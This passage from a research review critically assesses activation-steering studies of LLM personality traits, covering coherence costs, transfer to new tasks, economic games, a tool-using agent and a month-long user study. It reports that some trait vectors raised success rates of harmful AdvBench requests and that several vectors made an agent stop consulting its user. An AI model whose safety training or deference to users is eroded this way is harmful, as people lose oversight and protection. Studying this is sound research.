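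Their truthfulness test is slightly more relevant. The system raised the coefficient for dependability, and accuracy rose by 0.03 and 0.02 in two models and didn't change in the third. However, adding the dependability vector had barely changed the trait score in their main experiment, so this was a mild intervention. The system steered more actively in role-play conversations, where a judge compared steered and unsteered replies for depth and relevance. The judge preferred the steered reply between 48% and 61% of the time across six models, which suggests that moderate steering doesn't necessarily make replies shallow or irrelevant.

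To test safety, Feng and colleagues did use a fixed strength. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards each of ten traits with α = 1 and gave it harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. Without steering, 25.3% of the requests succeeded. The figure rose to 29.8% for inventive and 29.1% for careless, and fell to 21.1% for nervous and 20.5% for consistent. The other six traits changed it by at most 1.3 percentage points.

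The researchers argue that a trait compromises safety when steering can induce it and safety training hasn't targeted it. The pattern is loose, since nervousness was also easy to induce but made attacks less successful. The changes in attack success are also small enough that the experiment needs repeating. If the researchers used all 520 of AdvBench's harmful instructions once, the standard error of a difference between two independent rates would be nearly 3 points, so even the largest changes would be less than two standard errors from zero. Comparing results for each request could be more precise. Applying the same design to MMLU and mathematics, with α fixed at 1 and then at 2, would provide the test of ability that was missing with the adaptive system.

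### Comparing methods at equal coherence

A method can look stronger because the researcher steered harder and accepted less coherent text. It is fairer to tune each method to the same coherence and then compare trait scores. Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the two coefficients whose coherence lay just above and just below a target of 80 out of 100, then interpolated the trait score between them. For example, if one coefficient gave a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 60, and the next gave 76 and 70, the trait score at a coherence of 80 would be 65. Matching coherence also avoids the need to compare coefficients across methods, where they aren't comparable.

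Their own method starts from the shifts that a prompt causes. These vary greatly from token to token. An instruction to be sycophantic strongly affects the ends of sentences and the points where a reply could turn towards or away from flattery, but has little effect on many tokens in between. A constant vector pushes them all equally. The new method instead uses

h′ = h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

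Here z is the steering direction, and λ(h) is the steering strength, which the method computes from the current activation. When w · h + b is negative, the method does not steer the token. Training adjusts z, w and b until the steered activations match those under a prompt that asks for the trait.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested it on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in three models, having tuned its settings on two other traits. At a coherence of 80, the average trait scores were as follows:

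| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Learned constant vector, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Learned and token-dependent, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Learned constant vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Learned and token-dependent, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

The token-dependent method beat the difference of means in every model, but the source of the gain differed between models. In the two Llama models, most of it came from learning a better constant vector. In Qwen, all of it came from varying the steering between tokens, and the learned constant vector did slightly worse than the difference of means. When the method steered every layer, constant vectors did almost as well as token-dependent ones. The learned methods also steered the tokens of the question, while the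 difference of means steered only the response, but this choice made no substantial difference in the paper's other experiments.

They repeated the comparison at a stricter standard, the coherence that prompting achieved. The difference of means scored only 29 to 35, while prompting scored 91.5 and 95.7 in the two Llama models and 71.6 in Qwen. The token-dependent method at all layers scored slightly higher than prompting in the Llama models (92.5 and 96.4) and much higher in Qwen (83.9).

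This result can hold even though Yang and colleagues found that the same all-layer method had more side effects than a prompt, because steering and prompting can be equally coherent and still differ in other ways. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that the method's advantage over prompting came with a noticeable drop in relevance when they steered Gemma-2-2B towards general concepts.

### How much of the cost is avoidable?

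Much of the loss of coherence seems to come from the difference-of-means method rather than from the trait itself. In the Llama models, the learned methods roughly doubled the trait score at the same coherence, so a sycophantic or evil response can be coherent. If a standard persona vector makes the text incoherent before the trait is strong enough, the model may still be able to express the trait fluently with a better vector or with steering at several layers.

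The learned methods do less damage to the model's performance, but they copy what happens under a prompt that asks for the trait, so they may also copy the role-play style that comes with it. Doing less damage therefore doesn't make the vector a more valid representation of the trait.

Adding vectors probably always has some side effects, because a large enough vector will swamp the rest of the activation, however good its direction is. For methods with adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues generally found that side effects grew with the strength of the concept. They didn't test personality traits, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of vector.

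Other losses may be part of the trait. A model steered towards hallucination ought to do worse on a test of truthfulness, and a careless model might well make more mistakes in arithmetic. To separate these losses from damage caused by steering, a researcher could adjust a prompt and a vector until the judge gives the prompted and steered models the same carelessness score, then give both models the same mathematics test. If the steered model makes more mistakes, the carelessness that the judge measures can't explain the difference.

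## Does trait steering hold up outside the questions it was built on?

Researchers usually test a trait vector on held-out questions from the same set they used to extract it. The same language model wrote all of these questions, so they are similar in length, format and phrasing. Developers want to steer models in other settings, such as when they write emails, run as agents or talk to the same person for weeks. If a vector works on a task very unlike the extraction questions, that is stronger evidence that it controls the trait. A failure on such a task is harder to interpret, because the task, the surrounding prompt and the scoring have often all changed at once.

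### Choosing statements from a questionnaire

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, stayed close to their source material. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain every answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character. The researchers then recorded the model's activations as it answered ten ordinary questions in keeping with each description.

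Instead of taking a difference of means, they used linear regression to find a vector w that predicts a trait score s from an activation a:

s ≈ w · a + b

Here b is a constant. The method uses the whole range of scores, whereas a difference of means only compares two groups. But Frising and Balcells first averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, and ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals. As with Braun's classifiers, there are far fewer points than entries in an activation, so a close fit is weak evidence. In a separate test, which provides better evidence, the vectors distinguished adjectives for the high end of each trait from those for the low end.

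In the steering test, the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. With the most reliable vector, its picks moved from introverted to extraverted as the steering coefficient rose. Frising and Balcells tested coefficients only up to 0.4 in magnitude, because the model's output turned to gibberish beyond that.

They report that five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire used to build the vectors, but six appear in the questionnaire as they print it, including four of the five introverted statements. The overlap matters because the character descriptions explain answers to these same statements. The most reliable vector came from activations averaged over the prompt, which contained the description, so it may partly represent text about parties and keeping quiet. A vector from the model's own answers worked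 less reliably, and one from the last token of the prompt didn't work.

Open-ended questions gave a weaker result. Frising and Balcells asked the steered model, for example, to describe a difficult decision or speak to an unhappy customer. They saw little change when they read the answers, but they didn't score them, so they could have missed a small effect. They added the vector at every layer, but only at the final token of the input. If that means the vector acted once, before the answer began, these long answers received much less steering than answers in studies that steer every token.

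### When the prompt and the vector disagree

Frising and Balcells also repeated the statement test with a description of an extraverted person in the prompt. The model picked extraverted statements at every steering coefficient, so steering had no visible effect. This is a problem for developers because most chatbots have a system prompt that describes how they should behave.

The vector may still have had some effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) analyses steering using the log odds of a concept, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence. If the prompt and the vector each add to the log odds, then

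log odds = effect of the prompt + effect of the vector

Suppose the description adds 5 to the log-odds of an extraverted choice and the strongest coherent steering subtracts 3. Steering then lowers the probability of that choice from 99% to 88%, so the model still usually makes it. Without the description, and starting from even odds, the same steering would lower the probability to 5%. Recording these probabilities would show whether a vector has no effect or is too weak to change the choice, which researchers can't tell by only counting extraverted choices.

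A weakened effect would be consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that vectors steer less on average when an instruction encourages or discourages the behaviour. The vector may also suit an assigned character less well, because a trait's vector changes with the persona used to extract it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, expected the opposite. They chose a vector over a prompt partly because they thought participants would find it harder to override with their own instructions. The two views are compatible if the vectors differ in strength. Kirk and colleagues trained their vector specifically to produce the behaviour, while Frising and Balcells used one they had fitted to predict questionnaire scores. A participant's passing request is also probably weaker than a full character description.

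A direct test would apply each vector at several coefficients under each of several descriptions, from mildly introverted to strongly extraverted. Frising and Balcells tried one trait and one extraverted description, which shows that a prompt can override a vector but not how often this happens.

### From short questions to summaries and emails

A vector can also fail because the task gives the model little opportunity to express the trait. Subbiah and colleagues built vectors for 36 writing styles from short questions, such as how to make good coffee. They then used the vectors to steer two small open models that were summarising documents or turning them into emails. They took 25 documents from each of nine sources, including news stories, film reviews and discussions of research papers. Most of the styles aren't personality traits, but a few, such as sarcastic, assertive and intensely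 emotional writing, come close.

Some styles became much weaker in the new tasks and others much stronger. In both models, writing in the second person and using headers transferred poorly, while the style of a tweet became far more prominent. More styles weakened in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that distinctive styles fit summaries less naturally because summaries are impersonal. The loss of the second person also makes sense, since a summary of a news story doesn't naturally address the reader as "you" the way advice on public speaking does.

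These changes can't all be attributed to the vectors, because the scoring changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Subtracting one score from the other requires a common scale, such as one where −2 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 100. A text that neither follows nor violates a preference would get a 0 from GPT-4o, or 50 on the common scale, but GPT-4.1-mini might score the same text near 0 because the style is absent. A weak vector would then seem to improve by about 50 points even if the text were identical.

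Two other effects could enlarge the gap. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector on the short questions, so some of those scores would probably have fallen on any new test. Tweet style's score would probably have risen, because it was initially among the ten least effective styles in both models. Summaries also tend to be short, like tweets, so part of the style may have come from the task. Comparing the steered summaries with unsteered ones would separate the effect of the vector from that of the task.

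Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering depends heavily on both the task and the judge. They could estimate the two influences separately by having both judges score both sets of texts. If GPT-4.1-mini also found that headers had become rarer in the summaries, the loss would be real.

They also argue that monitoring with these vectors may be unreliable on data that differs from the responses used to extract them. This is plausible, but they tested steering, not detection, and a vector that steers summaries badly might still detect sarcasm in them.

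Realistic writing tasks often call for several preferences at once, but the results of combining vectors are discouraging however they are scored. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two vectors on the original short questions, with the original judge, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points from using each vector alone. For Qwen, the best combination scored 63.0 and 49.7 on the two traits, with a coherence of 75.9. Making the vectors orthogonal left coherence at 36.8. Most methods of combining four vectors produced no net expression of the requested styles in the summaries and emails.

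### Does a change in self-description change behaviour?

Frising and Balcells measured how a model describes itself, which may be a poor guide to how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-descriptions with behavior in 12 chat models with 1.5 billion to several hundred billion parameters. They assigned personalities with prompts rather than steering.

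One set of prompts made the model agreeable, and another gave it strong self-control. The researchers expected agreeable models to be more sycophantic and self-controlled models to take fewer risks, as people with those traits do. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model a moral dilemma, asked again after stating that the user held the opposite view, and scored it on whether its answer changed. To measure risk-taking, they used a card game in which the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, risking a penalty for each bad one.

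Both sets of prompts strongly changed the answers to personality questionnaires. Sycophancy changed only weakly and inconsistently across three ways of writing the prompt, with one highly significant result and others near zero. Risk-taking didn't change reliably under any of the three. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompts affect how a model presents itself more than how it behaves.

If a prompt can raise a model's agreeableness score without changing how it treats a disagreement, a steering vector might do the same, so a questionnaire alone can't validate the vector. This concern applies particularly to persona vectors, because researchers extract them from responses to this kind of prompt. If the prompts mostly change how the model presents itself, the resulting vector may capture little else.

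But the study can't show that steering fails to change behaviour. Adding a vector can push activations further than any prompt does, and may have different effects. Han and colleagues also relied on links between traits that hold in people. An agreeable assistant could be kind but still keep its own view on a moral dilemma. The sycophancy test would then miss a real change in agreeableness. A test of altruism would be more direct, since someone who becomes more altruistic should give more away.

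*Interpolative Decoding* (2025) found a closer match between personality and behaviour. It varied the strength of three traits from HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality, using a decoding method rather than an added vector. In the Dictator Game, the model gave away more as two of the three traits, including honesty-humility, increased. The traits' correlations with giving also ranked in the same order as in human studies. Whether changing a model's personality changes its behaviour evidently depends on the trait, the method and the task.

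### Money, trust and forgiveness

Several studies have used games to test whether vectors change what a model does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, unsteered Qwen2.5-7B gave away $15 of its $100 on average in the Dictator Game. With the altruism vector at a coefficient of 3, it gave as much as $55.

This is a large change in behavior, but interpreting it requires a control. A model that named amounts at random would give $50 on average, so steering that only disrupted its reasoning could also raise the amount given. Strong steering sometimes produced answers whose reasoning didn't match the final choice. When the vector was subtracted, giving fell slightly as the coefficient was lowered to −2, but stronger negative steering made the model more generous in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. The researchers suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Disruption would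 also explain this result, and the paper reports no random-vector control that could distinguish the two explanations.

The model's explanations are evidence that steering did more than disrupt its output. The word "kind" appeared about once per response at a coefficient of 3 and almost never without steering, while "utility" became more common when the vector was subtracted. These changes fit the trait, although they are only changes in wording.

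*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) has clearer evidence, because its vector worked in both directions. The paper applied a vector derived from the Dictator Game to other games, including the Trust Game, in which an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it. The unsteered model invested 16.4% of its money. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered it to 2.8%. Random answers would be unlikely to lower investment that far. The vector also raised contributions to a shared fund in a public goods game.

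These tasks are fairly similar, since all of them ask a model to divide or commit money. A model might also invest more because it expects a larger return, not because it is more generous. *Persona Vectors in Games* shows that generosity and expected return can be partly separated. It built another vector for the expectation that other people are altruistic. When the model predicted how much another player would give, this vector changed the predictions more than the ordinary altruism vector did. Applying each vector separately in the Trust Game and asking the model to predict its return would help show why investment rises.

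The most worrying result was for forgiveness. As the steering coefficient rose, GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered model's responses as more forgiving in every game, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving in several of them. In the Trust Game with a partner who had previously kept everything, for example, the strongly steered model's responses mentioned rebuilding confidence, and it sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, its responses were more likely to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and emphasise what it might gain by investing. There was a smaller mismatch between ratings and choices in a game about compensating someone for a past loss, where altruism ratings tripled but the amount offered rose by only 50%.

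The forgiveness vector would have passed a rubric-based test. But its written definition included giving second chances and being willing to restore trust, and a model that sends less money after a betrayal is trusting its partner less. A small payment could be defended as a sensible form of forgiveness, but it doesn't fit that definition.

All these games were brief, and most were played once. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) applied Big Five vectors to Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in a ten-round game where each player chooses to cooperate or defect in every round. The opponent always cooperated, always defected or chose at random, and the scores included how often the model retaliated and forgave. Forgiveness here is a pattern of choices over several rounds, which is closer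 to a disposition than a single payment is.

### An agent that can act or ask

A model acting as an agent has more choices than one playing a game, and its actions can be recorded and assessed without a judge. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. In 50 scenarios involving coding, research, communication or data analysis, the model could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Yap ran every scenario without steering and under 35 steering conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs of up to five turns each.

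The five target traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (how bold the model's approach is) and deference. To build each vector, Yap wrote prompts meant to bring out a high or low level of the trait and passed the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder. Yap then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's features to distinguish high prompts from low ones, and converted the probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream.

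Steering for autonomy gave the strongest result. With a coefficient of 2, requests to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per run, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other tool calls has a Cohen's d of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43), so the effect is large but its exact size is uncertain. The model also started running code, which it had never done unsteered. These counts don't measure whether it completed more tasks. A vector for tool use, for instance, produced 4.26 calls per run at a coefficient of 3, but 88% of them were web searches.

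Yap then measured the effect of every vector on every trait. The figures below are values of d at a coefficient of 2:

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Effect on autonomy | Effect on tool calls other than asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

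Every vector changed at least one other trait as much as its own, or more. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly shift one disposition, to act independently or to defer to the user, and differ mostly in which tools they encourage. Their effects overlapped even though the vectors were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of at most 0.086. Most of the vectors came from different layers, which makes their cosines hard to compare, but the tool-use and risk vectors shared a layer and had a cosine of −0.065. Ong and colleagues also found that low cosines did not guarantee separate effects.

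However, the measures exaggerate how much the five vectors affect a common disposition. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, even if it does nothing else. Deference is the same measure reversed. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on autonomy but no significant effect on tool calls other than questions to the user, so they mostly stopped the model from asking without making it act. Only the other three vectors replaced requests with actions, so the evidence for a single disposition comes mainly from them. Inactivity can't explain the autonomy vector's result, because the share of runs without tool calls fell from 38% to 30%.

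The table also shows a more basic failure of validity. Adding the deference vector made the model less deferential, and adding the persistence vector made its runs shorter. Yap describes deference as a borderline success because steering with it increased useful-looking actions, but someone who added the vector to make an agent consult its user would get an agent that consulted less. The definition may explain part of the mismatch, since Yap's deference includes following instructions literally, which an agent can do without asking anything.

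### A vector that predicts a trait but doesn't steer it

The tool-use vector provides a close comparison for the risk-calibration vector. Both came from the same autoencoder at the same layer and had similar lengths. Their probes were almost equally accurate on held-out prompts, with an R² of 0.795 for risk and 0.792 for tool use. Yet the tool-use vector increased tool use, while the risk vector only suppressed requests to the user. Yap interprets the risk direction as a by-product that accompanies bold or cautious behaviour without causing it.

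This directly supports treating reading and steering as separate uses that need separate evidence. But the probe predicted which kind of prompt the model had received, not how boldly it later behaved. It could have reached the same accuracy by recognising the wording that Yap used to ask for boldness. The behavioural measure was also narrow. It was the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, so an agent that tried an unfamiliar approach using only web searches would have scored zero for risk. The experiment shows that an accurate probe can fail as a steering vector, but it leaves open whether this probe had found risk-taking.

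Stronger steering didn't help. For the autonomy vector, the effect was about the same at a coefficient of 3 as at 2, and at 5 every run ended without a tool call. Yap places this collapse above 5, but the detailed results show that it was complete at 5, so it began somewhere between 3 and 5. The deference vector caused the same collapse at 3 when Yap steered every token. The scoring rule would count all these runs as perfectly autonomous, so a researcher who tuned the coefficient on that score alone could choose a setting at which the agent never calls a tool.

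The timing of steering also mattered. Adding the autonomy vector only while the model was writing had no detectable effect (d was 0.13 and 0.02 at coefficients of 1 and 2), but adding it only while the model processed the prompt gave a d of 0.61. With 50 runs per condition, the standard error of d is about 0.2, so steering during writing could still have a small effect. Yap suggests that this model decides whether to ask or act before it starts writing, and that its recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text, pass the decision on. Many persona-vector studies steer only the tokens of the response, and their success with tone doesn't guarantee that the same method would change an agent's decisions.

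Yap didn't test a random vector or an ordinary difference of means. The random vector matters more for the claim about a single disposition, because if random vectors of the same length also stopped the model from asking for help, the effect common to the five traits would reflect disruption rather than a shared cause.

### Four weeks of conversation

Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing steering in everyday use. They trained a vector for relationship-seeking, which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths from −1 to 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with steering strength, while coherence showed no significant trend.

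They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about politics. Those with a relationship-seeking version saw it as more like a friend and less like a tool than those with a relationship-avoiding version did, by 14.5 points. The first group also found their version more engaging and likeable, but not more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.3).

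This is good evidence that steering can work in ordinary conversation, because people wrote their own messages on two very different kinds of topic and no language model had to judge the main outcomes. The result for helpfulness is some evidence of discriminant validity, because a vector that made people approve of everything should have raised helpfulness too. Steering did still affect some other impressions. Participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalised.

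Relationship-seeking consists largely of how a chatbot talks, so people's impressions measure it more directly than they would measure sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues also trained their vector instead of taking a difference of means, so standard persona vectors might do worse.

The results are also a reason not to simply choose the coefficient with the highest trait score. People became most attached to the version with a coefficient of 0.5 and found it more engaging than the version with a coefficient of 1. If a developer wants a friendly chatbot, the strongest setting that stays coherent may be too strong.

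### Long conversations, products and larger models

None of these studies measured whether a steered trait keeps its strength through one long conversation. Yap's runs had at most five turns, and Kirk and colleagues' conversations lasted only minutes each, though they were repeated over weeks. Across those sessions, the relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first to 4 in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to people getting used to the chatbot, which is reasonable because views of it as a friend or a tool showed no such decline. But people's reactions only indirectly measure whether the model's behaviour changed.

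Feng and colleagues' system doesn't fill the gap either. It sets new coefficients before each response, so if a trait remained visible over many turns, those updates might be the reason.

The effect of a fixed vector could either last or weaken over a long conversation. The experimenter adds the same vector at every token, so the push stays constant even as the system prompt gets further back. The model's earlier replies also stay in its context, and a long record of extraverted replies may act like a description of an extraverted character. But the user's messages accumulate too, and if they call for a different manner, the growing context could outweigh the vector, as the character description did in Frising and Balcells.

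An experimenter could test whether steering holds up over a long conversation by scoring the same trait at the first, tenth and fiftieth turns, with a fixed coefficient and scripted user messages. The experimenter could also switch the vector off halfway through. If the trait persisted, the conversation itself would be sustaining it, and removing a faulty vector wouldn't immediately restore the model's normal behaviour.

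None of the studies tested a trait vector in a deployed product. Kirk and colleagues worked in a monitored research setting, with participants who had agreed to talk to the chatbot every weekday. Customers write longer and stranger messages, and companies add their own system prompts, retrieved documents and safety filters. Each of these could change how well a vector works.

The two largest models these researchers steered each have 70 billion parameters and belong to Meta's Llama 3 family. Han and colleagues tested larger models, but only with prompts. Outsiders generally can't steer closed models because they don't have access to the activations. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model are therefore weak evidence of what a trait vector would do in a much larger one, and the developers of the largest models are best placed to check.
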